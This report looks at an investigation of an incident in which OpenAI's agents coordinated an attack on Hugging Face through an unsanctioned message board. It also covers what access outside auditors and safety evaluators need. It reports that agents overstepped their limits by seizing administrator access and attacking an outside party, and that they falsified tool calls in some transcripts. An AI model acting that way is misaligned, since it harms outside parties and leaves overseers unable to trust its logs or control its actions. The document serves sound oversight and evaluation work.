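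METR's investigation in August 2026 shows what outsiders can do with a very large record. In July, OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They received:

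- a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the material, worth roughly $400,000

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would find agents that acted but could miss those that read the board and did nothing. For the third visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts by searching for use of the board. The investigators could then compare the agents that joined the attack (about 700) with all the agents on the board (about 1,200), a much better way to study what the messages led to.

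They tested the transcripts' completeness much as an auditor would match two logs, by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

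The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also looked for tampering and found that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. These cases were small tests and easy to recognize, but more ambitious tampering might have left no visible sign. OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

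Wijk and colleagues couldn't read everything, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The model that did the analysis had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

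From the record, the investigators could establish roughly how many agents took part and trace messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them. They had weaker evidence of why the agents acted, and described motives more cautiously than the number of agents. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators couldn't replay those agents' decisions with a message removed.

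OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators could say whether the company had redacted anything important that they hadn't been able to describe. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or how the behaviour arose in training.

### The access that assessors need

METR had already called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists the access it asked for, which was more than it later received from OpenAI:

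| What METR asked for | What the August investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One publicly available model, but not the main one |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since training was outside the scope |

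METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This resembles replaying a run with one read removed, but it tests what the model learned in training instead of what it read during the run. It is also much more expensive because it requires retraining the model.

Access has since improved at Anthropic, which announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was written under an older arrangement. The reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments, but they can't check whether the company left out an incident.

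Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors also need early access. Outsiders have often tested a model only shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. An assessor who arrives at the end therefore needs logs from the whole period, which the company must have kept.

Giving auditors better access doesn't necessarily let the public check their findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence.

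### What different users need from the record

The same log serves people with quite different questions:

| User | Main question | What they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | What else did the agent reach, and is it still happening? | Fast searches forward from the suspicious read |
| Compliance officer | Did the company permit each access and follow its rules? | Complete entries with the principal, the reason and any approval |
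| Financial auditor | Are the payments genuine, authorized and correct? | Samples from the bank's list, and confirmation from outside the company |
| Safety evaluator | Why did the model do this, and would it do it again? | Full transcripts and the ability to run the model |

A security team can accept many false links if it gets an answer within minutes, because blocking one extra payment for an hour does little harm. A compliance officer can't accept missing entries but can often manage without knowing what influenced the agent. In Real Story Group's examples, compliance staff want proof that an agent respected consent rules for German customers, while finance staff want to know why it exceeded a spending limit. Proving that the agent respected consent rules requires a log of reads and checks, but explaining the overspending may require a replay. Real Story Group recommends recording "reason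 codes" for key decisions, but a code chosen by the agent is still a declared reason.

Financial auditors have an advantage because they can check the company's log against a bank statement or a supplier's reply. They also have to assess whether controls worked throughout the period, so a perfect record of one payment isn't enough.

Safety evaluators have the hardest task, because there is little agreement on what they should audit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, an approach partly based on independent audits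 in other industries. "Our monitoring covers every file that an internal agent reads" would be a suitable claim, because an evaluator could plant a few files for an agent to read and check whether the monitoring recorded them.
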